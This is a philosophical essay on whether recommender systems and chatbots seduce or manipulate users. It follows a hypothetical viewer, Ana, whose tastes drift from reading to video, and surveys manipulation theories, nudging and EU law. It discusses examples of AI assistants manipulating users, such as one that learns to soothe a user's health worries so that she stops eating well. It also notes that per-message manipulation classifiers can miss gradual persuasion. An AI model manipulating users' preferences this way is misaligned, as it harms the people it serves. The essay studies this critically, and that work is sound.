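The philosopher Eric Cave's *Unsavory Seduction* (2009) places some seduction between courtship, which is innocent, and rape, which is always wrong. In a later paper, *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, he tries to explain what is wrong with such seduction when it involves no force or lies. He defines seduction broadly, as leading someone who was unwilling to have sex to become willing, out of sexual desire. Much of this is harmless. A man might spend time with a woman doing things they both enjoy, hoping she will grow fond of him. If she does, he has given her something she already wanted.

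Cave contrasts this with a scene from Neil Strauss's book *The Game*. Ross Jeffries, a well-known "pickup artist", asks an uninterested waitress questions that make her remember what attraction feels like. He links these feelings to certain gestures, touches and objects, then uses those cues to attach the feelings to himself. Jeffries changes the waitress's motives without engaging her reason. Changing someone's motives isn't wrong in itself, since anyone who wins a friend over with a good argument does it, and neither is doing so without engaging their reason, as lovers do during foreplay. Cave therefore has to explain why the combination is wrong.

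His answer is that it undermines people's capacity to manage their own motives by reflecting on them. In his sense, one person bypasses another's reason by changing her motives other than by encouraging beliefs that would, if true, count in favour of the change. This definition is narrow. It excludes lying, because a lie gives the listener an apparent reason, and it also excludes a man's pretending on a first date to be fascinated by his companion's uncle. But Cave's objection extends well beyond sex. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales of drinks and popcorn by flashing messages on the screen for a thirtieth of a second. The claim was a hoax, but Australia, Britain and the United States banned the practice within a few years, and Cave thinks people object to it for similar reasons.

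Cave admits that his account misses some cases. In one, Pat desires Sam but doubts that Sam is good for Pat in the long run, and resolves to go without sex for a month. Sam charms Pat until Pat's arousal overwhelms the resolution. This looks like the same kind of wrong, but Sam has only strengthened a desire Pat already had. The alternative account in *Seduction, Rationality, and Willpower* (Barton, 2017) fits this case better. Barton denies that any mental capacities are rational in themselves, and thinks it can even be valuable not to know what triggers an attraction. He worries instead about seduction that wears down a person's willpower.

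Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, argues that seduction is in itself neither good nor bad. People sometimes want others to sweep them off their feet, and he thinks one of seduction's good features is that it can engage latent desires indirectly and without argument. So it matters whether a seducer draws out a desire or creates one. In Ana's case it is hard to say which happened. It was already true on Monday that she would want a full evening of video once she was used to a mixed one. If that is enough to make the desire latent, then every habit a person could acquire is already latent in them, and no seducer ever creates a desire. A latent desire must therefore be something more, such as a curiosity about video that Ana would have recognised in herself on Monday.

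Ana's tastes change through habituation, which Cave lists as a way to bypass someone's reason. But she had a good reason to accept the mixed evening, since she would enjoy it more than her usual one. Her choice on Tuesday therefore engaged her reason, although the later shift in her tastes did not. Jeffries's waitress was in a similar position if she answered his questions because she liked the conversation.

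### "I know what you're thinking"

*Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization*, by Alfano, Carter and Cheong, describes seduction in four steps that do not depend on sex. The seducer claims to know what the other person is thinking, and the other person agrees. The seducer then suggests doing something, and the other person agrees to that too. The idea behind the YouTube audit came from this account.

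Whoever makes the opening claim presumes authority over another person's mind. The claim also creates closeness, because little is more personal than someone's thoughts. It can even help make itself true, because people partly discover what they think by hearing others describe their thoughts and finding that the description fits. Successful seduction is often robust, meaning that the person would stay committed even if circumstances were somewhat different. Ana's refusals on Thursday and Friday are at least consistent with this.

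Alfano and colleagues argue that websites can seduce users in two ways. In top-down seduction, designers sort the world into categories, which invites users to accept that they already think in those categories. In 2017 the American political site The Daily Caller had a menu called "The Issues" with three entries: defence, education and energy. People tend to treat the options in front of them as the only ones, so a reader who picks one of the three has partly accepted that these are the issues that matter. Breitbart, another political site, labelled some stories "Black Crime" and had no equivalent label for other races. Alfano and colleagues think that associations like these make later appeals to vote for or against a candidate more effective.

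This is a very loose use of the word "seduction". Any site needs some categories, and every reader of The Daily Caller saw the same menu. Its designers were not claiming to know any particular reader's mind.

Bottom-up seduction is closer to the ordinary idea of seduction because it uses data about the individual user and about similar people. Alfano and colleagues treat reasoning as asking and answering questions, where each question depends on earlier answers. A search engine can suggest the question while the user is still typing and then select the answers, leaving the user little to contribute. In their example, based on searches in June 2017, someone interested in alternative energy types "alt" and Google suggests "alt right". She accepts out of curiosity and watches a video by *The Atlantic* about the white nationalist Richard Spencer. She lets YouTube choose what to play next, and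 two videos later she is watching a white supremacist account's tribute to Spencer.

Nobody has to plan such a route, since Alfano and colleagues say that bottom-up seduction can happen without anyone's agency except the user's own. Like the audit, the example shows that a path was open to users, but not how many took it. Users also probably wouldn't see a feed's suggestions as insight into their minds. They ignore most of what a feed recommends, and a suitor who guessed wrong that often would not seem perceptive. But users may be more forgiving of a feed, because scrolling past a bad guess takes almost no effort.

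### Attractors

Alfano and colleagues explain why people get stuck using dynamical systems theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how a system's state changes over time. A set of variables, *x*, describes the state, and a law, *L*, determines how it changes. An attractor is a set of states that the system moves towards from any nearby state, and the states from which it does so form the attractor's basin. They compare this to a star's gravity, which at first pulls a drifting object slightly, bringing it closer to where the pull is stronger. A repeller does the opposite, pushing the object further away each time.

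Both kinds of technological seduction can work like this. A partisan site's categories affect which stories its readers notice and which sources they trust, making them less receptive to anything that might draw them away. In a personalised system, each click changes the profile that determines the next suggestion. A reader who tries to escape the partisan site by searching for news herself may get results that reflect her old searches.

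Ana's week is a very small system of this kind, with her habit as the state. Suppose the service offers M to anyone used to R, and V to anyone used to M. Then V is an attractor, and all three habits are in its basin. If the service offers only V, someone used to M still moves to V, but someone used to R stays there. Ana's ratings are the same in both cases. Her movement depends on the service's choice of offers as well as her tastes, so she could know her own tastes perfectly and still not know which habit she would end up with.

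Alfano and colleagues do not write down such a law for real readers or measure the size of any basin. Their theory describes how people could get stuck, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

### Seduction and other kinds of influence

Typical cases of seduction differ from other influence in several ways:

| | Does the person accept each step? | Does a desire change? | Does the influencer give reasons? | Is anything hidden? | Does the influencer intend the result? |
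|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Not usually | Yes |
| Seduction | Yes | Yes | Few, and they do little of the work | Often the purpose | Usually |
| Temptation | Yes, against their better judgement | An existing desire gets stronger for a time | Not usually | Not usually | Not always, since a cake can tempt |
| Deception | Yes, because of a false belief | Not usually | False ones | The truth | Yes |
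| Coercion | Only under force or threat | No | Only the threat | Not usually | Yes |

Coercion is the easiest to rule out in Ana's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Aquinas held that coerced acts are not voluntary because they go against the person's inclination, whereas Ana followed hers every evening. The service could still have wronged her without coercing her. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues that some seduction is always wrong to some degree, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of desperate circumstances.

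A person can also accept each step without accepting where the steps lead. Ana agreed to each evening, but nobody asked her on Monday whether she wanted to become someone who watches video all evening. Autoplay weakens her consent further, because the next video plays even if she does nothing. A chatbot user is more active, since the conversation stops unless she types.

Seduction differs from deception and temptation in that it changes what a person wants. If Ana was mistaken about what she was watching, her case is more like deception, at least if the service knew. If she acted on impulse, it is more like temptation. If her tastes changed, seduction is the best description. The boundary between seduction and temptation is not sharp, as Pat's case shows, and giving in to temptation once can be enough to start a new habit.

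A chatbot could do any of these in a single conversation. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating as badly as before and is content with that. The assistant deceived her if it soothed her with false claims about fast food, and tempted her if it mentioned burgers whenever she was hungry. If months of gentle reassurance led her to care less about her health, though she understood the risks, then "seduced" seems the right word.

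Recommenders give hardly any reasons. A chatbot can give as many as the user will read, so it can look more like a persuader than it is. On Cave's definition, the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' experiment may have bypassed people's reason in one respect and engaged it in another. Warmth is not in itself a reason to want more AI companionship in future, but the chatbots also encouraged the belief that AI systems are conscious, which might be a reason if it were true.

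Ana can see the film that the service offers her on Tuesday, but she cannot see that people who accept such offers tend to want a full evening of video by the next day. The service may have records of this pattern. Likewise, the waitress could see and hear everything Jeffries did without knowing why he did it. A chatbot's purpose can be even harder to see, because a friendly remark that keeps a user talking looks just like one that does not. But seduction does not require secrecy, since people sometimes know that someone is seducing them and enjoy it.

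### Whether there can be seduction without a seducer

The case against calling a recommender a seducer is that it has no desires, takes no personal interest in Ana and risks nothing. In *Vulnerability is the gateway to pleasure*, LaChance Adams connects intimacy with respect, curiosity and a willingness to be vulnerable. A lover risks being ridiculed, or falling in love and being unable to leave. If Ana refuses an offer, the service records the refusal and offers something else.

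Jeffries also risked very little. He was demonstrating a technique over dinner to two men who wanted to learn it, and he showed no interest in the waitress as a person. Yet he is clearly a seducer. Involvement and risk may make some seduction good, but seduction doesn't require them.

There are also good reasons to call this seduction. A recommender can record everything Ana has watched and use that to choose what to offer her. It can wait to offer a full evening of video until she is ready to accept it, and it never needs to force her. If a person treated her with this much attention and patience, and she ended up wanting what she had first refused, most people would call it seduction.

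Intention is the harder problem. Cave thinks deliberate changes of motive differ from accidental ones in the same way that a planned drowning differs from an accidental one. The world changes people's motives all the time without engaging their reason. He argues that this amounts to hijacking another person's efforts to manage their own motives only when someone does it on purpose. Alfano and colleagues say they are neutral about whether artificial systems can be agents.

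The closest Ana's service comes to having an intention is that its offers depend on their effects. In the version where a mixed evening brings only 0.4 hours of viewing, the service offers it only because it will change her tastes. The service would stop making the offer if that effect disappeared, so the change is not an accident, though this still falls short of wanting her to change.

Sometimes the operator's intention can make up for the system's lack of one. If a company's managers wanted people to lose interest in books and chose a system because it had that effect, they would be seducing people through the system, much as someone might through a letter. They would not need to have heard of Ana, just as a fisherman can intend to catch fish without having a particular one in mind.

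More often, the managers want hours of viewing, and the change in Ana is a side effect they may not know about. Alfano and colleagues distinguish negligent designers, who may improve with good guidance, from reckless and malicious ones, who will need regulation. By this distinction, a company that has never checked whether it changes its users' tastes is at most negligent. A company that finds such changes in its own data and carries on is at least reckless, even if it would be just as happy to get the hours some other way. Ana has a complaint against the second company because it foresaw the change, even if it didn't aim at it.

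Even when the operator intends the change, no single party does everything that Jeffries did. The managers have the aim, while the system has the detailed information about Ana and selects the offers. This division makes little difference to blame, because people are responsible for what they do with their tools, but it makes it harder for Ana to protect herself. She can watch a human seducer for signs of what he wants, but a row of film posters gives her no such signs, and a chatbot may give her misleading ones. If it produces the sentence "I missed you", she may look for the motives of a lonely friend and never think about the company's.

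A recommender can therefore change what Ana wants as a seducer would, even if nobody set out to seduce her. To blame someone, she would need to find a person who intended the change, knew about it or should have checked for it.

### When teaching leaves the same record

Suppose Carla watches video every evening. On Monday a librarian offers her a long novel, and she refuses. On Tuesday he offers her some short stories, which leave time for a film, and she accepts. By Wednesday she wants the novel, and on Thursday and Friday she turns down suggestions that she go back to watching video. Her ratings could match Ana's exactly, with "video" and "reading" swapped. The library may judge its staff by how much people read, just as the service counts hours of viewing.

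Most people would say that the librarian taught Carla to enjoy novels, but the tools that describe Ana's path give the same results for Carla's. Carla's preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, an improvement sequence leads from her first habit to her last, and her last habit is an attractor.

Elster noticed a similar problem in the 1980s. According to Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, he regarded habit and learning as two kinds of lasting preference change that look alike from outside. For example, a farmer who has worked in the city goes back to the country because he misses it. He may be attached to what he was used to, or he may have tried both and now know which is better.

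Elster also thought an observer might be able to tell changes that simply happen to people from changes they plan for themselves, because the first kind tend to overshoot and the second do not. The fox who cannot reach the grapes, for example, goes as far as deciding that they are sour. Mongin objects that Elster gives no way of testing this, and that many real cases are mixed. A soldier who asks to go to the front to become braver might come back indifferent to suffering, in which case a change he planned has still gone too far.

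Carroll and colleagues make the problem precise with two mathematically identical cases, those of Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, and Diana, the reluctant exerciser. Suppose a system could face either case, and that it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A general rule that chooses the best policy from the mathematical structure alone will be wrong about one of them, because it must treat both cases alike.

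Designers could write a special rule for each of these examples, but not for every hobby, holiday destination or political party that a social media feed might move someone towards. Carroll and colleagues point out that even the assumption about Diana is open to dispute, because she may have every right to stay on the couch in peace.

One could object that the two cases match only because the model leaves out relevant facts. Perhaps the system lied to Bob, or Diana hired the trainer because she knew she would resist. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could record everything relevant for every kind of influence, especially as ratings. They add that if ratings from different people, or from one person at different times, have no common scale, two cases could have the same numbers even if every rating were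 accurate.

This answer is convincing, but it shows only that nobody can distinguish teaching from seduction by the offers, ratings and choices alone. It doesn't show that the two are really the same, or that the difference depends on who is telling the story. Alfano and colleagues reach a similar point in a practical proposal. They suggest that search and recommendation systems automatically look for attractors, such as pages with many routes in and few routes out. Because some attractors are harmless or even useful, computer scientists, social scientists and humanists would then examine the results.

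Those examiners would need facts that are not in the log. For Carla, they might ask whether the librarian told her on Tuesday that he hoped the stories would lead her to novels, and whether he would have stopped if she had asked him to. They could ask the same about Ana's service, and whether it would have kept offering her mixed evenings if her later viewing had depended on her staying fond of books.

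## Tests that look at how the influence works

Many philosophers judge influence by its method. One question about the librarian's method is whether he told Carla what he was hoping for, and the answer does not depend on whether she is better off reading novels. Judging by method is attractive in Ana's case because nobody has to decide whether a 6 for video in one preference state is worth more than a 5 for reading in another.

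El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish judging how persuasion works from judging its outcome. Suppose someone gives a father good reasons to cook his child a nutritious meal, and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The outcome is bad, but the persuasion was not wrong. Manipulation, on the usual view, is wrong in itself because it fails to respect a person's ability to think for herself, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong.

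### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count influence as manipulation if it is intentional and hidden, and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain that the hiding matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist one they would have rejected. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, recounts one of the examples behind the definition, a leaked Facebook document about using young people's posts and pictures to work out when they felt stressed or useless. An advertiser with that information could reach a teenager when she was least able to judge an offer, and she would not know why the advertisement had appeared then.

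Ana's case is harder to classify, because she can see the service's offers but not where they tend to lead. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it or even that it exists, and they doubt there is a general answer about which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. If ignorance of the training were enough, almost every recommender would be covert. The rest of the definition doesn't fit Ana's case well either. Getting used to things is hardly a weakness in decision-making, since people come to like olives and opera the same way. By this test her path is probably acceptable, unless the service chose evenings when she was too tired to think.

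But people can also manipulate others openly. El-Sayed and colleagues note that Klenk has argued against making covertness a condition of manipulation, and their own example of a fitness coach could be a counterexample. The coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise, but he also shames a client about her body. This may work even if she knows exactly what he is doing.

Carroll and colleagues reply to such cases that someone who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice, and the client has others, since she can cancel her sessions. It seems more natural to say that the coach manipulates her openly, in which case manipulation does not have to be hidden.

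### Influence that has to stay hidden

In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) sets a narrower condition. He understands autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. An influence is covert, and undermines autonomy, if it explains a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. It isn't enough that the person hasn't noticed it, because most preferences form without anyone noticing. A scientist who could have been a concert pianist may never have consciously compared the two lives, yet she could probably explain her choice if asked.

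If Elster's fox realised that he had stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, he could no longer explain his change of mind by saying they were sour. Colburn therefore regards sour-grapes adaptation as always covert. Someone who knows that her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have responds to the same kind of limit, but without hiding anything from herself.

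Ana's books were within reach all week, so this isn't a case of sour grapes. Suppose a friend tells her on Friday that she prefers video because she has got used to it. She could agree, as people readily do about coffee without sugar, and go on preferring video for the same reason. Her habituation therefore isn't covert in Colburn's sense, and by his test she has no grounds for complaint. It would be different if she had lost her library card and then decided that novels were dull.

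Colburn considers a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. As Crisp observes, people could learn about the frames and still want ice cream, so the technique doesn't seem to depend on secrecy. Colburn replies that the explanation of their desire would then change. Either they would find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they would disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving.

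This saves the definition, but it makes the test easy to satisfy, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want. A cinema could plant the desire in its customers, tell them so in the foyer, and leave them to find their own reasons for it. The influence would no longer be covert, even though none of them would be queuing without it. Colburn does leave open whether a preference must meet further conditions to count as a person's own.

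### Whether the influence would survive an announcement

A publicity test asks whether an influence would still work if the influencer announced it in advance. Crisp's example, which Colburn also discusses, is a brand of cosmetics called Pongo Peach. A customer says she buys it to look good, but she buys it because persuasive advertising has linked the brand to her unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to buy these cosmetics would be laughable. The reasoning behind the test is that if a method would fail once explained, it probably relies on something people would reject if they saw it clearly.

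Suppose the service added a notice to Tuesday's offer that most viewers who accept a mixed evening want a full evening of video the next day. If Ana thinks only about the coming evening, she still rates the offer at 6 and reading at 5, so she accepts and the influence passes the test. If she also cares about what she will want on Wednesday, she may refuse, and the same influence fails. It is odd that how far ahead she looks should determine whether the service treated her properly. But this test is easier to apply than most, because the company could show the notice to a random half of its users and count how many still accept.

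Some harmless influence also fails the test, such as planning a surprise party, which would be spoiled if the guest of honour were told. A defender of the test might answer that people need to announce only the general practice, so that anyone who hates surprises can tell their friends. This works among friends, but a company could claim to have done the same with a sentence in its terms of service. A user who has read that a service "personalises your experience" still doesn't know where a particular offer is likely to lead.

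### Bypassing deliberation

On other accounts, influence is objectionable when it doesn't engage a person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow the ethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, and manipulation that counters it, by stirring up emotions or desires that she notices but that go against her considered judgement. Their definition covers chatbot output that is likely to change what people do, believe or prefer by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. It doesn't require intent, which makes it easier to apply to software.

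If Ana watched on impulse, the service worked against her reason. If her tastes changed, the verdict is mixed, as it was under Cave's account of seduction, because her choice engaged her reason but the habituation did not. It would be hard to condemn the service for the habituation alone, since Carla's librarian and piano teachers also rely on habituation.

Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of what can happen to people who smoke or text while driving. The pictures give no new information and work on the emotions, yet they are not clearly manipulative. One reply, which El-Sayed and colleagues support, is that emotion can be part of good reasoning. Fear of lung cancer fits the danger, so a picture that causes it may help a smoker reason well. But this reply only works when there is a danger for the fear to fit. Ana's fondness for video is neither accurate nor inaccurate, so it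 is difficult to say that the service made her worse at judging anything.

El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that long conversations allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. One remedy they discuss is software that classifies text as manipulative or not. A company that used it to check each message separately might approve every one and miss their cumulative effect.

### Carelessness about reasons

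Another test looks for the fault in the influencer's attitude. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. A recommender would fail a similar test if its process were not at all sensitive to whether users have good reason to do what it leads them to do.

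Ana's service does badly by this standard. It chooses offers based on hours of viewing, and it would make the same offers if video were ruining her sleep, provided she kept watching. This test counts against the service more clearly than any of the others, although Ana chose freely every evening and no offer was false.

But many harmless sellers are indifferent too. A baker who cares only about sales may put honest labels on good bread because honest labels sell. His customers have good reasons to buy it, and he doesn't manipulate them. Competition and labelling laws keep his methods tied to his customers' reasons, whatever his motives, so he is not much like someone who drives without looking, who is at fault even if the road turns out to be empty. This suggests that the method should respond to people's reasons, whether or not anybody involved cares about them. Ana's service could move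 in that direction by making fewer of the kinds of offers that viewers later regret.

### Where the tests disagree

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four dimensions. There is an incentive if influencing a person would increase the reward a system gets in training. There is intent if the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and the last dimension is harm. Three versions of Ana's service show how these can come apart:

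| | Incentive to change her tastes | Intent to change them | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It plans for tonight only, and a mixed evening brings 1.5 hours | No | No | Partial | Disputed |
| It plans two evenings ahead, and a mixed evening brings 0.4 hours | Yes | Arguably | Partial | Disputed |
| The same as the second version, with an honest notice | Yes | Arguably | Little | Disputed |

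"Incentive" here means a gain that comes from Ana's changed tastes, which is narrower than an influence incentive because the latter includes side effects. In all three versions, Ana moves from reading to a mixed evening to video if she accepts the offers. A rule that applied only to intentional influence might forbid the second version and allow the first, though Ana couldn't tell them apart. If the rule applied only to hidden influence, it might forbid the second and allow the third.

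Whether the second version has intent depends on the definition. Under one approach described by Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The service qualifies, because it would stop offering mixed evenings if they no longer led to full ones. Another definition, by Henry Ashton, requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result. A service that predicts total viewing from past records may foresee Ana's extra hours without representing her tastes. If intent were left out, a system that tried something manipulative once, while exploring at random, would count as a manipulator.

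Whether the offers harm Ana is disputed because it depends on which of her ratings count. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Ana would have been better off without the offers by her Monday ratings (5 for reading, 2 for video), but worse off by her Friday ratings (3 for reading, 6 for video). Some researchers avoid this problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. But then a program that chooses maths exercises to improve a pupil's understanding would be manipulative, even if the pupil had asked for it.

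### Authenticity

Brown asks whether recommenders help people be their authentic selves, and finds that they both help and hinder. He focuses on two parts of authenticity. One is acting on desires that a person endorses on reflection, which requires their preferences to agree with their meta-preferences. The other is understanding oneself well enough to know what those desires are.

Recommenders hinder the first because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to the desires people endorse. If Brown watches a video for twelve seconds, the service can't tell whether he enjoyed it, despised it or had stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song as evidence that people often use their phones more than they would like. It offered people limits on screen time that were hard to override. Without being paid to use them, 78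 per cent set binding limits and kept them until the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

But recommendations can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". The suggestions led her to question her sexuality, and she worked out the answer herself. Brown contrasts this with an invented case in which a recommender shows Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, a lot of content for conservative Muslims because of where she lives. Farah concludes instead that she must be behaving like a conservative, and she sees less of her relatives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their suggestions.

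An explanation might not be enough for Ana. House's recommendations drew her attention to something already true of her, whereas the service's earlier offers helped produce Ana's present tastes. By Friday Ana's home page may be full of films. The page would reflect those tastes accurately, but she might wrongly conclude that she was never really a reader. The explanation "because you watched two films on Tuesday" would be true, but it wouldn't correct her mistake.

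### Whether disclosure is enough

Suppose the service tells Ana everything it knows, including what it maximises and what usually happens to viewers like her. If she understands this and meaningfully assents, on Carroll and colleagues' view the service is persuading her. But knowing about habituation doesn't stop it, so if she accepts Tuesday's offer, she will still rate a full evening of video at 7 on Wednesday. Similarly, someone can recognise everything a seducer is doing and still fall for him.

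Disclosure can give her a chance to refuse, but only if it comes early enough. On Tuesday she still ranks a full evening of video last, so she has a reason to use the information. By Friday she no longer has that reason, and she might read the notice with interest and still watch.

It also matters what she is agreeing to. If she knows only that software picks films she is likely to watch, she has agreed to let it show her films that appeal to her. To agree to a change in her tastes, she would need to know that one was likely, and the company may not know this itself. It is also hard to check whether users have understood. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether a system changed them can prompt them to say yes, and that even designers don't fully understand some of the systems they build.

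A person can also consent to an influence whose workings stay hidden. A user might ask a recommender to get her interested in mathematics without wanting to know how it does so. Colburn mentions someone who has failed to change his own character and knowingly asks an expert to change it using covert techniques. Ana could likewise have told the service on Monday that she would like to learn to enjoy films. That request would have done more to make the service's influence acceptable than fully explaining its ranking formula to someone who had never wanted to change.

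### How the law uses these ideas

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that the rules against manipulation are scattered across many areas of law, which makes it hard to build a consistent account from them. European Union law now has several rules that bear on recommenders and chatbots, which combine the philosophical tests in different ways.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative systems. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the 2023 draft, which sets several conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because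 these conditions must all be met, the ban is much narrower than any of the philosophical tests. It would not cover Ana's path, since she could make an informed choice about each evening and nobody has shown that she suffered significant harm.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 applies only to online platforms and doesn't cover practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection.

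The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would close much of this gap. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An annex would ban particular designs in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten, including false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras.

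Most of these designs concern buying, but the proposal could also cover a service that sells nothing to its users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so Ana would make one whenever she stays for another film.

The proposal also covers addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) say in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposal and the proposed KIDS Act, on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their operative provisions. According to Stanciuc, services would have to let adults disable features that encourage compulsive use, if the designers intended this effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from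 online scams* (2026) gives endless scrolling as an example of such a feature.

Critics object to this part from both sides. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. This is a good objection to "excessive", because you can't tell from hours of use alone whether people are enjoying a gripping series or can't stop watching it. It is weaker against "compulsive", since someone who keeps watching after she has decided to stop is in a different position from someone absorbed in a novel. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but thinks it leaves too much of the work to users. An off switch does leave the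 work to them, and it would mainly help people who know they have a problem and manage to find the setting.

The proposal is not yet law. When the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog examined it on 12 November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet taken positions. The rules would apply twelve months after the regulation entered into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

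Even if the proposal passes unchanged, the way the service influenced Ana would probably remain legal. She is an adult, the service told her nothing false, and she could refuse every offer. The off switch would do little for her, because on Tuesday she has no problem to solve and by Friday she likes her evenings as they are. The new limits on personalised advertising might not help either, because they cover minors and sensitive personal data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the article on personalised advertising contains no such ban. The proposal would probably also do little for an adult who knows that a friendly chatbot is software and gradually comes to want more of its company, unless its developers could have foreseen compulsive use.

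The ban on materially distorting economic behaviour is the rule most likely to cover such cases, since staying to watch would count as a decision. But a court would first have to decide how much Ana would watch if nothing had distorted her behaviour. It might use the half-hour she watched on Monday or the three hours she now prefers, and it could not determine which is right by examining the service's methods.

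## Tests that ask which of the user's preferences should judge

A court could ask Ana herself whether the service had made her worse off, but her answer would depend on the day. Suppose she accepts both offers, so that she spends one mixed evening and then nine evenings watching video. The alternative is to read on all ten. Her total ratings for the two courses are:

| Ratings used | Accepting both offers | Reading every evening |
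|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 6 + 9 × 2 = 24 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Those she has each evening | 6 + 7 + 8 × 6 = 61 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Those she has after accepting both offers | 4 + 9 × 6 = 58 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

The service harmed her according to the first set of ratings and benefited her according to the other two, so people could agree on every fact about her evenings and still disagree about whether it harmed her.

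### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's defence of nudges comes close to using the last set of ratings. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick a particular option without removing any others, such as by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Thaler and Sunstein think a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that this means the judgement people would make after the nudge if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no biases or temptations.

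These conditions would deal with Ana's case if she had been mistaken about a series or had watched on impulse, but they do not help if her tastes have changed. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this difficulty in 2019. Pettigrew illustrates it with a man who prefers to remain childless until the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, even though it went against what he wanted and produced the approval that justifies it. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein accepts that people may be grateful for a nudge only because it changed what they like.

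Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that for life-changing decisions the test may have no single answer, because people might be happy either way. Ana, too, would approve of whichever outcome had happened. Once she is used to video, she rates a full evening of it three points above reading, but she would have rated reading three points higher if the service had left her alone.

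*Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their phrase. One covers many cases but no longer rules out paternalism. The other makes it more meaningful to say that people want the choices they are nudged towards, but covers far fewer cases.

An obvious fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. The nudge to adopt would then fail the test, because the man would have objected beforehand. Pettigrew considers this version but finds it unsatisfactory, and looks for an alternative in his own theory of how to make choices that will change one's values.

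In Ana's case, the result depends on whether the test covers one offer at a time or the whole path. She prefers M to R both before the first step (6 against 5) and after it (6 against 4). She also prefers V to M both before the second step (7 against 6) and after it (6 against 4). A company that checked each offer separately would find nothing wrong. If a person's preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, every offer they accept will pass, because getting used to an option never undoes the preference that led them to choose it. The service can fail the test only if the end of the path is compared with the beginning, when Ana rates V at 2 and R at 5.

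### When old and new preferences agree

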